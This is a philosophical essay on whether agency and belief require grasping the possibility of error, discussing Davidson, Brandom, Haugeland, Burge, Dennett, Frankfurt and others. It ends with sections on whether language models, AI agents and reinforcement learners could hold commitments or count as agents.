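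Sellars argues that "is green" is a more basic idea than "looks green". Many empiricists held the reverse, that we first know how things look to us and then work out how they are. When John says that a tie looks green, he reports an experience that involves the claim "this is green", but he declines to endorse that claim. He couldn't hold back the claim if he didn't know how to make it. He must also know that daylight is the right light for judging colours. Sellars thinks that having the concept of green requires knowing this, so somebody who merely says "green" in front of green things in good light doesn't yet have the concept.

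This requirement is severe, because it seems to imply that John had no concept of green until the electric lights were installed, although he had been selling green ties perfectly well.

Sellars's argument about knowledge is easier to accept. Suppose someone says "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green. We can learn from him that a green thing is present, as we can learn the temperature from a thermometer. Sellars denies that this is enough for the speaker to *know* that it is green. The speaker must also recognise that his reports are reliable signs of green things. On this account, to say that somebody knows something is to place him in what Sellars calls the logical space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says".

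This seems to lead to a regress, because to know that my colour reports are reliable, I need to have observed that they were right in the past, and those observations would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replies that I only need to know *now* that I was looking at green things on those occasions. As a child I may have said the right words without expressing any knowledge.

This standard applies to knowledge, and someone can believe that a tie is green without meeting it. Sellars also holds a broader thesis, which he calls psychological nominalism, that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts depends on language. If that is true, Malcolm's dog is never aware *that* the cat went up the oak. But the argument about the reliability of reports doesn't establish this broader thesis.

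### The parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom turned these ideas into a general account of concepts. Wanderer points out in *Parrots* that Brandom has often introduced this account by asking how a parrot that reliably says "Raawk, that's red" in front of red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, stipulates that the parrot can be exactly as reliable as the person. They share a disposition to respond differently to different things, which is very common. Thermostats and land mines have it, and so does iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. But the parrot doesn't understand what follows from its noise. It doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". Brandom uses *sentience* for the kind of awareness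 that parrots have and *sapience* for the understanding of concepts.

A person who says "That's red" also undertakes a commitment, which the parrot does not. Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as making oneself responsible. Suppose a witness tells the police that the car that hit a cyclist was red. She has committed herself to its not being green. The police can ask what entitles her to say so, and she can answer that she saw it from across the road. If they then tell her that the street lamps there make green cars look red, having seen it is no longer enough, and she has to find better grounds or withdraw the claim.

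If she had said only that the car *looked* red, then according to Brandom she could not have been wrong, because she would not have committed herself to anything. Sellars says that such a remark reports how the car looked as well as declining to endorse the claim that it was red, which leaves some room for a mistake about how it looked. They agree that she could be wrong in claiming that the car was red.

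Brandom requires a practical grasp of error. The witness has to treat some claims as incompatible with others, and when somebody challenges a claim of hers, she has to give reasons for it or withdraw it. She may be able to do this without thinking about beliefs as such. So his requirement is weaker than Davidson's, at least on the surface, and he explains more clearly what a creature would have to do to meet it.

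This requirement is still a condition on thought, because Brandom holds that a response counts as a belief only if it has a place in reasoning. Like Kant, he treats both judgments and intentional actions as commitments for which the agent must have reasons, so he applies the requirement to agency too. But his two-part division groups the dog with the land mine, at least with respect to understanding. The dog may have no commitments, but that alone doesn't rule out something in it that can explain its behaviour as a belief would.

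Commitments may not need language either. Chimpanzees give a call, the pant grunt, to higher-ranking chimpanzees, and others can treat the call as an acceptance of lower rank. Perhaps a chimpanzee that gives the call makes itself answerable for how it behaves afterwards. If so, some forms of responsibility are simpler than giving reasons.

### Giving up the whole framework

Sellars wrote that science is rational because it can "put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". The American philosopher John Haugeland made the willingness to do this central to his account of how thoughts can be about things, a property philosophers call *intentionality*. A map of Leeds is about Leeds because people made it and use it that way. Its intentionality comes from them, so Haugeland calls it *derivative*. Intentionality that does not come from elsewhere is *original*.

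In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland says that explaining original intentionality amounts to explaining how one can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. His example is science. Scientists have a theory that allows some conceivable results and rules out others, and experimental skills that may produce a result the theory rules out. Someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist.

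Haugeland develops this account in *Authentic intentionality* (2002), where he distinguishes three levels of self-criticism. An episode from 2011 illustrates them. Physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have.

1. They had to ask whether they had carried out the measurement correctly. They eventually found a badly connected optical fibre that had thrown off the timing.
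2. They also had to ask whether the method was good enough. They had compared long pulses of protons with the pattern of neutrino arrivals, and some physicists doubted that this could fix the timing so precisely. The team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses.
3. If the result had survived all this, physicists would have had to consider giving up part of the theory of relativity.

The third kind of criticism is rare, and Haugeland thinks it requires a deeper responsibility than the everyday effort to make theory and observation agree. Without it, scientists could explain away every awkward result, and their theory would never be at risk.

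In chess, the rules settle what counts as a bishop, so nobody could discover that bishops had been moving incorrectly for centuries. If a scientific community's standards for identifying errors settle what counts as a neutrino in the same way, it is hard to see how the whole community could be mistaken. The third level of criticism is supposed to avoid this problem, but *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland's account remains close to conventionalism, the view that such matters are up to us.

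I think a bigger problem with taking science as the model is that science criticises itself unusually often, which makes it a poor guide to what thinking in general requires. People knew everyday facts, such as where they had left their coats, long before anyone had a theory to abandon. The immune system comes to match the microbes that attack the body, and this is no accident, but nobody takes responsibility for the match. Even if this isn't cognition, it shows that something can fit the world reliably without criticising itself.

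Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the deeper responsibility must exist "at least sometimes and in some people" for there to be the original intentionality distinctive of humans, so he doesn't require it of everyone who has a thought. His condition concerns a shared achievement, the understanding of a world of objects that can prove us wrong, and most people who benefit from it will never face a scientific revolution. An individual doesn't need that much to have a belief, let alone to act.

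### Asking whether a desire is a reason

Haugeland also applied the idea of responsibility to conduct, where a person can distinguish what others tell her to do from what she ought to do. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, built an account of practical reasons around a similar ability in *The Sources of Normativity*. In her account, human beings can examine their own perceptions and desires, and ask whether a perception that inclines them to believe something is really a reason to believe it, or whether a desire that inclines them to act is really a reason to act.

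This allows for a kind of mistake that direction of fit leaves out. A woman's desire for a beer can't be false, but if she is about to drive, she may be wrong to treat it as a reason to drink one.

Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she has studied David Hume and believes that people disapprove of injustice because of its usual effects. This injustice would do only good, so she begins to doubt that her disapproval is a reason not to suppress the will.

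Korsgaard points out that if the lawyer can question her disapproval, she can also question her inclination to do whatever is useful. Korsgaard follows Kant in saying that the lawyer should ask whether she could will the principle of acting on that inclination as a law. A desire is a reason if she can endorse it on reflection.

If every authority needs the lawyer's endorsement, so does the authority of Kant's test, and the questioning has no obvious end. If some authority doesn't need it, reflection isn't the source of all her reasons. Korsgaard's answer depends on a person's normative conception of her identity, roughly her sense of who she is and what that requires of her. In a passage that Philosophy News reprints, Korsgaard argues that without such a conception you could have no reasons, "and because your consciousness is reflective, you could then not act at all".

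That is a condition on agency only for those whose consciousness is reflective. Korsgaard says that a lower animal's perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will. A dog therefore doesn't have the lawyer's problem or need her solution, and can simply chase the cat. Korsgaard gives a reason to think that *we* can't act without being able to question our desires, but she denies that belief itself depends on any such ability, so her view doesn't support the third condition.

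### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith applied Haugeland's ideas to AI in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that computers can reckon but cannot judge. Keer (2022) quotes his definitions in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. A system reckons when it manipulates representations without itself understanding what they are about. Judgment requires knowing the difference between appearance and reality, and deferring to reality when the two differ.

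In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith imagines that the coffee cup in front of him seems to leap two inches into the air. Because such things don't happen, he would take the appearance as evidence of a mistake, and suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk, or that there was an earthquake. Most physicists reacted to the fast neutrinos in much the same way. Smith adds that a system with judgment must also be ready to revise the concepts it uses to describe the world, and that it must have something at stake, being vulnerable to real threats and caring about getting things right.

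In another of Smith's examples, which Keer reproduces, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person might fall for the same trick, but Smith's point is that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick its user meant from whatever is in the drive.

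A programmer could make the computer check a serial number, but that is only a more detailed description, which a forged stick could also match. People rely on descriptions too, such as the colour of the stick or the label on it. But a person can also think that there was one right stick, and that this one is wrong however well it matches. The example isolates that thought well, but it doesn't show that no computer could have it.

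According to Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Smith holds that no current or proposed form of AI leads to genuine intelligence. The systems he considered mostly classified images or played games, so newer ones may do things his examples don't cover. To rule those out too, he needs to explain why reckoning could never amount to judgment. Keer found it hard to tell when Smith was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory.

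Smith also asks for far more than belief or agency requires. He compares judgment to *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, and presents it as a standard we hold adults to. In his example, a child lets a catastrophe happen and protests, "But I did everything you said!" The child lacks judgment, but she understood the instructions, had beliefs about what she was doing and acted on them. If agency required judgment in Smith's sense, children and quite a few adults would not be agents.

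### Could a machine be committed to anything?

Haugeland was confident that computers couldn't take responsibility. He told Pagondiotis that a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. But in the same interview he rejected John Searle's argument that a computer following rules for Chinese wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle imagines doing the processor's job himself without understanding a word. Haugeland replied that nobody expected the *processor* to understand, though perhaps the whole system could. The same reply works against his own argument. A processor can't refuse an instruction, and a neuron can't refuse to fire, but the whole system might still be able to refuse what somebody tells it to do.

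Another response tries to explain commitment in neurocomputational terms, as something brains achieve by processing information. It begins with the regularities of the environment in which the senses evolved and develop. For instance, light usually comes from above, and the visual system uses this to interpret shading. Expectations based on such regularities help determine what the brain can represent as an object. They also make some inputs surprising, much as a theory makes some experimental results surprising.

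One objection is that an expectation isn't a commitment. When a photograph lit from below makes a dent look like a bump, nobody holds the visual system responsible. Toribio calls this sort of case "mindless misrepresentation". The system works properly but gets something wrong, and it can't be responsible for the mistake. She distinguishes this both from a malfunction and from what she calls cognitive error, for which the system is responsible.

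The neurocomputational account has to add something to get from mindless misrepresentation to cognitive error. The best candidate is the ability to represent one's own representations deliberately, as someone does when she writes down an assumption to examine it. This ability might explain what makes commitment possible without fully explaining what commitment is. Even so, if ordinary brain processes make commitment possible, Haugeland and Smith need a further reason to deny that a computer could have it.

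The philosopher Ryan Simonelli starts from Brandom's own theory and argues that a language model could be sapient without being sentient. If understanding "red" consists in mastering its inferential connections, a model might learn them from text without seeing or feeling anything. It would be the opposite of the parrot, which responds to red things but can't draw conclusions. Brandom leaves some room for this, since he says that whether something is an artifact or a sentient animal makes no essential difference to Sellars's account of observation.

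But he also says that moves within language are empty unless some moves connect language to the world. A model trained only on text seems to lack that connection. Simonelli's case is stronger if the requirement applies to the language as a whole rather than to each of its users. A person born blind has never picked out a red thing by looking, but she shares her language with people who can see, and she can know that scarlet things are red and that nothing is red and green all over.

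Responsibility is harder to learn from text than inference. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour alone isn't enough to place them in the space of reasons. That may be right, but the parrot failed because of things it couldn't do. If a model can draw the right inferences and defend or withdraw its claims, the critic has to say what is still missing. Haugeland's answer is that the model doesn't care whether it is right, but caring may require the sentience that Simonelli wanted to do without. A less demanding answer is that commitments have to last. A witness who admits on Monday that she was wrong about the car, then repeats her original story on Tuesday as though nothing had happened, responded correctly on Monday but hasn't taken responsibility for what she said.

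## The case that belief does not need the concept of belief

A witness who retracts her claim that a car was red has to judge that what she said earlier was wrong. Believing the claim in the first place seems to require less. Believing that the car was red requires a view about the car, whereas believing that one believes it requires a view about one's own mind. People can have either belief without the other. Someone walking downstairs in the dark believes that there is another step without thinking about her belief. A man may sincerely think that he believes in his brother's innocence, though his locking up the silver suggests that he doesn't.

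It doesn't follow from logic alone that someone who believes something has the concept of belief. Babies catch measles without having the concept of measles, but nobody can make a promise without some idea of what a promise is. Davidson has to show that believing, like promising, requires having the concept.

Davidson thinks every believer must have the concept of belief, and in "Rational Animals" he equates having that concept with having "a belief about some belief". This doesn't start an infinite regress, because a single belief about a belief would meet the requirement for all of a person's attitudes, including itself. But it means a child can't start with simple beliefs about milk and blankets and come to think about those beliefs later. The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), thinks this gets the order wrong, since being able to believe things about one's beliefs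 seems to require being able to believe things. Davidson would have to say that the two abilities arrive together.

Davidson's interpretationism does not by itself show that believers need the concept of belief. On this view, to have beliefs is to be correctly interpretable as having them. That requires only that a believer be interpretable, and a dog barking up a tree is easy to interpret. Davidson also requires believers to interpret others, and he needs a separate argument for that.

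### Three concepts of belief

Roskies distinguishes full, intermediate and weak versions of the concept of belief, which differ in how much someone has to understand to have the concept. She tries each version in what she calls Davidson's Master Argument. She accepts that propositional attitudes require beliefs, but argues that no single version makes it true both that belief requires the concept of belief and that the concept requires language.

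Psychologists test for the full concept with false-belief tasks, in which a child has to predict how someone will act on a belief the child knows to be false. On the traditional view, children pass at about four. But two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs about the ball. So if the traditional view is right, belief doesn't require the full concept, and Davidson's argument fails. Some psychologists think that infants pass wordless versions of the task before they can talk. If infants do, the full concept doesn't require language, and Davidson's argument still fails.

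The weak concept is just an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies thinks this is what Davidson had in mind, because he connects belief closely with objective truth. She is willing to suppose that believers need this concept. But she argues that infants and monkeys have it without language, since they look longer when a hidden object isn't where it should be.

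To have the intermediate concept of belief, a creature must be able to attribute representational states to itself and others, though it needn't pass a false-belief task. Roskies finds no good reason to think belief requires this concept. She also doubts that belief requires language, though she admits the evidence on this point is the least secure.

In her view, Davidson's argument looks convincing because "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through. We take it in a weak sense when we agree that a believer must have the concept, and in a full sense when we agree that nobody could have it without language. This shift makes the argument invalid. If we keep to one meaning throughout, at least one premise is false or unsupported.

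In a commentary on Roskies, Ulrike Pompe-Alama largely agrees. She adds that the claim about language might be true if having any concept required language, but that it would then be hard to explain how children acquire concepts. She suggests that children may even need some practice attributing attitudes to people before they can develop the full concept of belief. In her view, we need the concept to recognise our own beliefs as beliefs, and perhaps to justify what we do, but not to have beliefs.

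Roskies aims much of her case at Davidson's claim about language, which isn't part of the chain from agency to the grasp of error. The weak concept of belief matters most for the chain, because she is prepared to accept it as a requirement for belief. She says that infants need only form an image of the toys behind a screen, compare it with what they see when the screen comes down, and go by what they see if the two differ. Malcolm's dog does about as much when it leaves the oak for the maple. This is error correction, but it needn't involve a grasp of error. If such a comparison is enough for the concept of belief, condition 3 may be true, but it excludes hardly any animals. If it isn't enough, the infants' long looks don't refute Davidson, but he still has to explain why a believer needs anything more.

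### Two kinds of surprise

Davidson's explanation relied on surprise, which he contrasted with being startled, as one might be by a slamming door. But a reaction can fall between the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes an account by the philosopher Peter Carruthers that uses Davidson's example of the coin. The woman's mind contains the information that there is a coin in her pocket, and now also that there isn't. A mechanism detects the conflict, releases chemicals that make her more alert, widens her eyes and turns her attention to the pocket. For Carruthers, being surprised is being aware of these changes.

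This reaction differs from being startled because it depends on what she expected. Someone who knew that the pocket was empty would not have reacted. But the mechanism responds only to the conflict between "coin" and "no coin". It works without the information that she *believed* there was a coin, so it doesn't require the concept of belief.

Davidson argues that anyone with beliefs must be open to surprise, and that anyone who can be surprised has the concept of belief. If "surprise" means a response to a failed expectation, the first claim is plausible, because a state that no evidence could disturb would hardly be a belief. But a creature could respond in this way without the concept of belief. Davidson therefore needs "surprise" in both claims to mean the thought that one's belief was false. That thought certainly requires the concept of belief, but his critics will deny that every believer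 is open to it.

Roskies's reply has a similar weakness. She treats infants' long looks as evidence that surprise doesn't require language, but they show only that the infants' expectations failed. Davidson could accept these experiments and still deny that the infants were surprised in his sense. However, he could then no longer use surprised behaviour as a sign of the concept of belief, which Roskies considered an advance in his method.

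A Davidsonian might also object that Carruthers's mechanism, which compares one content with another, assumes too much. It assumes that something in the creature already represents a coin as being in the pocket, and can therefore be wrong. The Davidsonian might ask what could make that state wrong if the creature has no idea of being wrong.

### How a frog can be wrong

The American philosopher Fred Dretske approached this question by considering how one thing indicates another. A ringing doorbell normally indicates that someone is pressing the button. When a short circuit makes it ring, it doesn't indicate this, so indication of this kind can't be false. But the bell is *supposed* to indicate that someone is at the door, and it can ring when nobody is. It has this function only because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske wanted to explain how an animal's states could be wrong without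 anyone having assigned them a function.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, found such functions in natural selection. A frog's visual system responds to small dark things moving nearby and makes the frog snap at them. Around a pond, many of these things are flies. Frogs today have this mechanism because it helped their ancestors catch flies, and so survive and reproduce. Catching flies is its function even when it fails, much as pumping blood is the function of a failing heart.

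Suppose someone tosses a lead pellet past the frog. The frog's visual system responds as it would to a fly, and the frog swallows the pellet. On this account, the frog was in a state that represented a fly, and the state was wrong. The frog doesn't need to know this for the state to be wrong, because the error depends on what the mechanism is for and what was in front of the frog.

One could object that the frog's state represented a small dark moving thing, so the frog made no mistake about the pellet. But we could explain away any mistake like this, by widening the content until it covers whatever caused the state. Millikan answers by looking at what the rest of the animal needs from the signal. Small dark moving things are no use to a frog's stomach unless they are food. This excludes pellets from the content, although it doesn't decide between "fly" and "food".

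Dretske looked for a more definite answer in learning. He proposed that an internal state gets a function of its own when an animal learns to use it to guide behaviour. Jerry Fodor objected that there is no sharp moment when the learning ends and mistakes become possible. The proposal also implies that no belief is innate, which Dretske accepted because he thought that beliefs explain learned behaviour. So a frog with an innate fly-detector wouldn't have a false belief when the detector misfires. Malcolm's dog could have one, since it has presumably learned a good deal about cats and trees.

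### Representing the world without representing how

The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects both Davidson's view and the biological one. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that accuracy is different from biological success. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his example of a predator detector that goes off too often. The false alarms might benefit the animal by making it stronger and more agile, but they would still be false. This is a good objection to the view that a state is accurate whenever it is useful. But Millikan can reply that the detector exists because it helped the animal's ancestors escape real predators, so an alarm with no predator nearby is false even if it benefits the animal.

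Burge's objection to Davidson concerns a view Burge calls Individual Representationalism. *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes his definition of it as the view that an individual can't represent the world objectively unless it can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible. One of these conditions is that things are independent of how the individual takes them to be. Davidson thinks a creature must have the idea of this independence, whereas Burge thinks it is enough that things are independent of the creature and that its senses respond to them in the right way.

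He takes his account of the right way from the psychology of vision. A round plate seen at an angle casts an oval image on the retina, and an oval plate at a different angle could cast the same image. The visual system usually represents the round plate as round, and continues to do so as the viewer walks around the table. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. They explain it by automatic processes that follow regular principles, but the visual system doesn't represent those principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. The processes can also go wrong, whether or not the viewer has any beliefs about illusions. For example, an Ames room is built crooked but looks square through a peephole, so a person in one corner looks far bigger than a person in the other.

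According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge thinks perception is so widespread among animals because it doesn't require a creature to represent what makes perception possible. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers this devastating to Davidson's view as a theory of perception, but finds some of Burge's readings uncharitable. Davidson was mainly concerned with thought. Keil's *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* quotes a late paper in which Davidson allows that a creature can see sights and hear sounds without propositional thought, and says only that perceiving *how things are* requires it.

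Burge agrees that perception is not propositional, so Davidson could accept that the dog sees the cat and still deny that it believes the cat is in the tree. Byrne argues in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception* that all perception involves belief, "even perception as practiced by lizards and bees", which would rule out this reply. Burge has shown that a creature's perceptions can be wrong even if it has no concept of error, but he needs a claim like Byrne's to show that animals have beliefs. Davidson then needs a special reason why beliefs can't be wrong in the same way as perceptions.

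### Acting for reasons without thinking about them

Condition 2 says that acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief. If animals have both, they should be able to act for reasons, and Glock (2019), in *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals*, argues that higher animals do. In earlier work, which Keil discusses, Glock appeals to a theory on which reasons are facts rather than states of mind. My reason for taking an umbrella is that it is raining, because the rain, not my state of mind, makes an umbrella a good idea. Likewise, the dog's reason for running to the maple is that the cat is up there. To act for this reason, the dog has to think about the cat, but it doesn't have to think about its own thoughts.

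But when the dog barks up the oak, it is not a fact that the cat is there. Glock therefore says that agents act in the light of the facts *as they see them*, and Keil objects that this brings belief back in. Keil adds that Davidson, read fairly, holds much the same view as Glock, since in Davidson's theory the mental event causes the action but the *content* of the belief makes sense of it.

Keil is right that facts alone aren't enough, but his reading of Davidson helps Glock. If the content of the belief makes sense of the action, it does so whether or not the agent thinks about having the belief. Keil still denies that animals act for reasons. He takes a reason to be an answer to the question of why someone did something, and he points out that animals neither ask nor answer such questions. But we can answer that question about the dog, and it isn't obvious why the dog would have to give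 the answer for it to be true.

Glock does not claim that animals think of reasons *as* reasons. Niederl (2021) argues in *Practical Animal Reasoning* that some of them can, by Glock's own criteria for having a concept. The case against condition 3 doesn't need this claim. Hurley holds in *Making Sense of Animals* that an agent who can't conceptualise her reasons can still act for reasons of her own. Such an agent may have only "islands of practical rationality" instead of Sellars's continuous space of reasons. For instance, a crow might be clever about hiding food from other crows but unable to apply the same reasoning to anything else. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, similarly distinguish between responding to evidence for a belief and reflecting on that evidence.

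The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett put severe limits on animal thought without denying animals beliefs altogether. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *Rationality* (1964) that creatures without language can't have beliefs about the past or general beliefs, because they can't express one kind without the other. When a dog digs under a hedge for a bone, we might credit it with the beliefs that it buried a bone there and that buried bones stay put. But nothing the dog does could express one without the other, and Bennett held that states which can't show up separately in behaviour aren't separate states. In 1976 he added that animals can't draw inferences. On his view, a dog may believe both that the cat is in the tree and that an animal is in the tree, but it can't infer the second from the first.

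If Bennett is right that dogs can't have beliefs about the past, no dog can be surprised in Davidson's sense, because that requires believing that an earlier belief *was* false. Bennett still allows that the dog believes the cat is in the tree. Davidson would reply that a state with no role in inference isn't a belief, but that reply depends on his holism and doesn't involve the ability to grasp error.

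### Dennett's thermostat and vending machine

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that having beliefs takes even less. We adopt what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we assume that it is rational and predict what it will do from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. If these predictions work well, then on his view it has those beliefs and desires, even if nothing inside it corresponds to them one by one. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which help us predict how an object will move although no part of the object is its centre of gravity. We predict what dogs will do in this way every day, so he thinks dogs have beliefs.

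Davidson agreed that these predictions work, but he used the heat-seeking missile to argue that they can work where there are no beliefs. Dennett doesn't think there is any further fact about whether something has beliefs once the predictions work. Critics object that thermostats would then have beliefs, since we can predict what they do by supposing that they want the room at 20 degrees. Dennett is willing to count a thermostat as a believer of the most rudimentary kind. His position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who is already sure that the missile has no beliefs.

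Another of Dennett's examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and if a metal slug puts it into the same state, we can say that the machine has made a mistake. Then someone ships the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas also put it into that state, because for years American mints struck them from the same stock as quarters. Once its new owner has chosen it to accept balboas, it makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett thinks that what our own thoughts are about depends on function and surroundings in the same way, and that sometimes there is no fact about which of two contents a thought has.

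### Fixing what a belief is about

A Davidsonian can use the same example to argue that the machine never had any beliefs, and that animals without a grasp of error have none either. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Davidson as saying that without shared reactions to common stimuli, thought would have "no particular content", and therefore no content at all. The frog's state could be about a fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a pattern on its retina. A biologist can choose whichever is most useful, but if the frog snaps just as readily at the next pellet, nothing it does favours one answer over another.

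The woman with the coin is different because, if she pulls a button out of her pocket, she can say that it isn't what she thought was there. Treating this as a mistake shows that her belief was about a coin and not just about something small, round and hard. If a creature never treats anything as a mistake, we are the ones who decide what counts as a mistake for it, and its state would not really be a belief even if we called it one.

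This is a better argument than the one from surprise, because it explains why belief might need a grasp of error. It is fairly convincing about the frog, but the dog stops barking up the oak and leaves when it sees the cat in the maple. If its state had only been about a tree that is good to bark at, seeing the cat elsewhere would have given it no reason to leave. The dog's correction helps show what would make its state wrong, even if the dog never thinks about that state.

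A grasp of error doesn't fix content completely either. Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an invisible explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have found is methane. If a visitor shows them some acetylene and they call it glug, are they making a mistake? They speak a language, and we can suppose they know they are sometimes wrong. But Dennett thinks nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that general kind.

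Other philosophers think there must be a fact about what "glug" meant. A Davidsonian might say that the tribe intended to talk about whatever the stuff really is, and that nobody could intend this without an idea of getting things right. That may be so, but it would only show that some beliefs require a grasp of error, and the dog's belief about the cat doesn't seem to be one of them.

In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock (2000) admits that attributing thoughts to animals involves some courtesy. He attributes only simple thoughts to them, and he finds even this a little incongruous, because words like "believes" have conceptual connections that go beyond anything in the animal's life. Starzak and Newen include him among the philosophers who think that animals' beliefs aren't propositional. On some views of this kind, the beliefs are more like maps or diagrams. A map can show the cat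 in the wrong tree, and the animal can update it, although the map has no symbol for maps or for mistakes. An animal with only such maps might have no beliefs about its beliefs, but it could still run to the oak because it wanted the cat and its map showed the cat there. Davidson gave the same kind of explanation for the man who boarded a plane to the wrong London.

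## The case that agency needs less than belief

Some philosophers think that a creature can act without any beliefs or reasons, even the simple ones a dog might have. They reject condition 1 of the chain, the step from agency to acting for reasons. If they are right, agency does not depend on whether belief requires the concept of belief.

### The spider and the strings

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised this objection in "The Problem of Action" (1978). As *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* quotes him, the problem is to explain the contrast between "what an agent does and what merely happens to him". Frankfurt pointed out that the same contrast exists in animals. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider doesn't move them. A person raising her arm differs in the same way from a person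 whose arm somebody else lifts. Spiders presumably don't have intentions or reasons, so these can't explain the contrast.

Frankfurt himself defined action in terms of guidance. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, his view is that a movement is an action if the agent is in control of it, whatever caused it. This doesn't require constant adjustment. Frankfurt describes a driver who coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the wheel or the brake. The driver is still guiding the car because he would step in if something went wrong.

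Guidance also accounts for the climber, whose case Davidson couldn't solve. The climber doesn't control his hand as it loosens, so the loosening isn't his action. Philosophers have since used guidance to explain habitual and automatic actions, although *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in their versions.

Frankfurt already saw one difficulty. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and a mechanism inside her adjusts them if the light changes again. The movement has a purpose, but she isn't the one guiding it. Agency therefore requires the creature itself, and not just something inside it, to guide the movement, and it is hard to say what that takes in a spider.

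*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks instead whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, which looks rather like carrying out a plan. But Frankfurt's argument would work with any creature that guides its movements without having intentions, and there are much simpler animals than jumping spiders.

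### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), looked for the simplest thing that could count as an agent. They proposed three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on how an observer chooses to draw it.
- **Asymmetry of interaction.** The system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings instead of only undergoing them.
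- **Normativity.** The system regulates these exchanges according to norms of its own, so that they can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane out of what it takes in. Currents push it about, but it also uses energy to turn the filaments that drive it through the water. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. If it swims away from the food, it has failed by a standard that nobody had to set for it, because without food it will fall apart.

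A bacterium can fail without having any beliefs. Some chemicals attract bacteria because they resemble sugars, although the bacteria can't digest them. Swimming towards such a chemical is a failure whether or not anything in the bacterium represents it as food. This kind of failure requires even less than fallibility does, because fallibility requires representing things as they are not.

Barandiaran and colleagues think that protocells, simple chemical systems that resemble cells, can be genuine agents. They also say that an agent needn't be alive, as long as its activity helps to sustain it. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces agency from protocells up to human autonomy, so on his view intentional action comes late in that progression.

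The AI agent that searches for a missing file has a weaker claim to agency than the bacterium. It acts on its surroundings by running commands and changing settings. But we decide whether "the system" means this run of the program, the language model (which may be handling thousands of other tasks at the same moment), or the model together with its tools. If it never finds the file, it has failed by its user's standard, but nothing in the system breaks down as a result.

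Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. He reasons that a program that interacts with an environment must be able to distinguish itself from it, that the program spends computing resources on the interaction, and that it has a goal, such as keeping its errors low or its reward high. The first argument is weak, since a thermostat interacts with a room without distinguishing itself from anything. The argument about goals is also weak, because Longin himself explains that the norms must come from the system, and programmers usually decide which errors a program should reduce. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros reached the opposite conclusion about current language models.

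A system might have beliefs without being a minimal agent, so minimal agency is not simply an easier version of Davidson's test. A language model could conceivably have beliefs and reasons while doing nothing to keep itself running. A program that rented its own servers with money it earned, and stopped running when the money ran out, would come closer to minimal agency, even if it understood very little.

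### Learning what leads to what

Reinforcement learning gives a program something more like an aim. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. In a maze, for example, turning left might earn one point immediately and then lead nowhere, while turning right earns nothing but leads to a room with ten points. A program that always took the largest immediate reward would turn left. Reinforcement learning can teach a program to turn right, because doing so lets it collect the ten points later.

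The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can produce agents because it makes systems sensitive to what is useful in this way. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung summarises Butlin's argument and agrees that the sensitivity must be learned. A program whose designer had hard-coded "turn right" would not have it.

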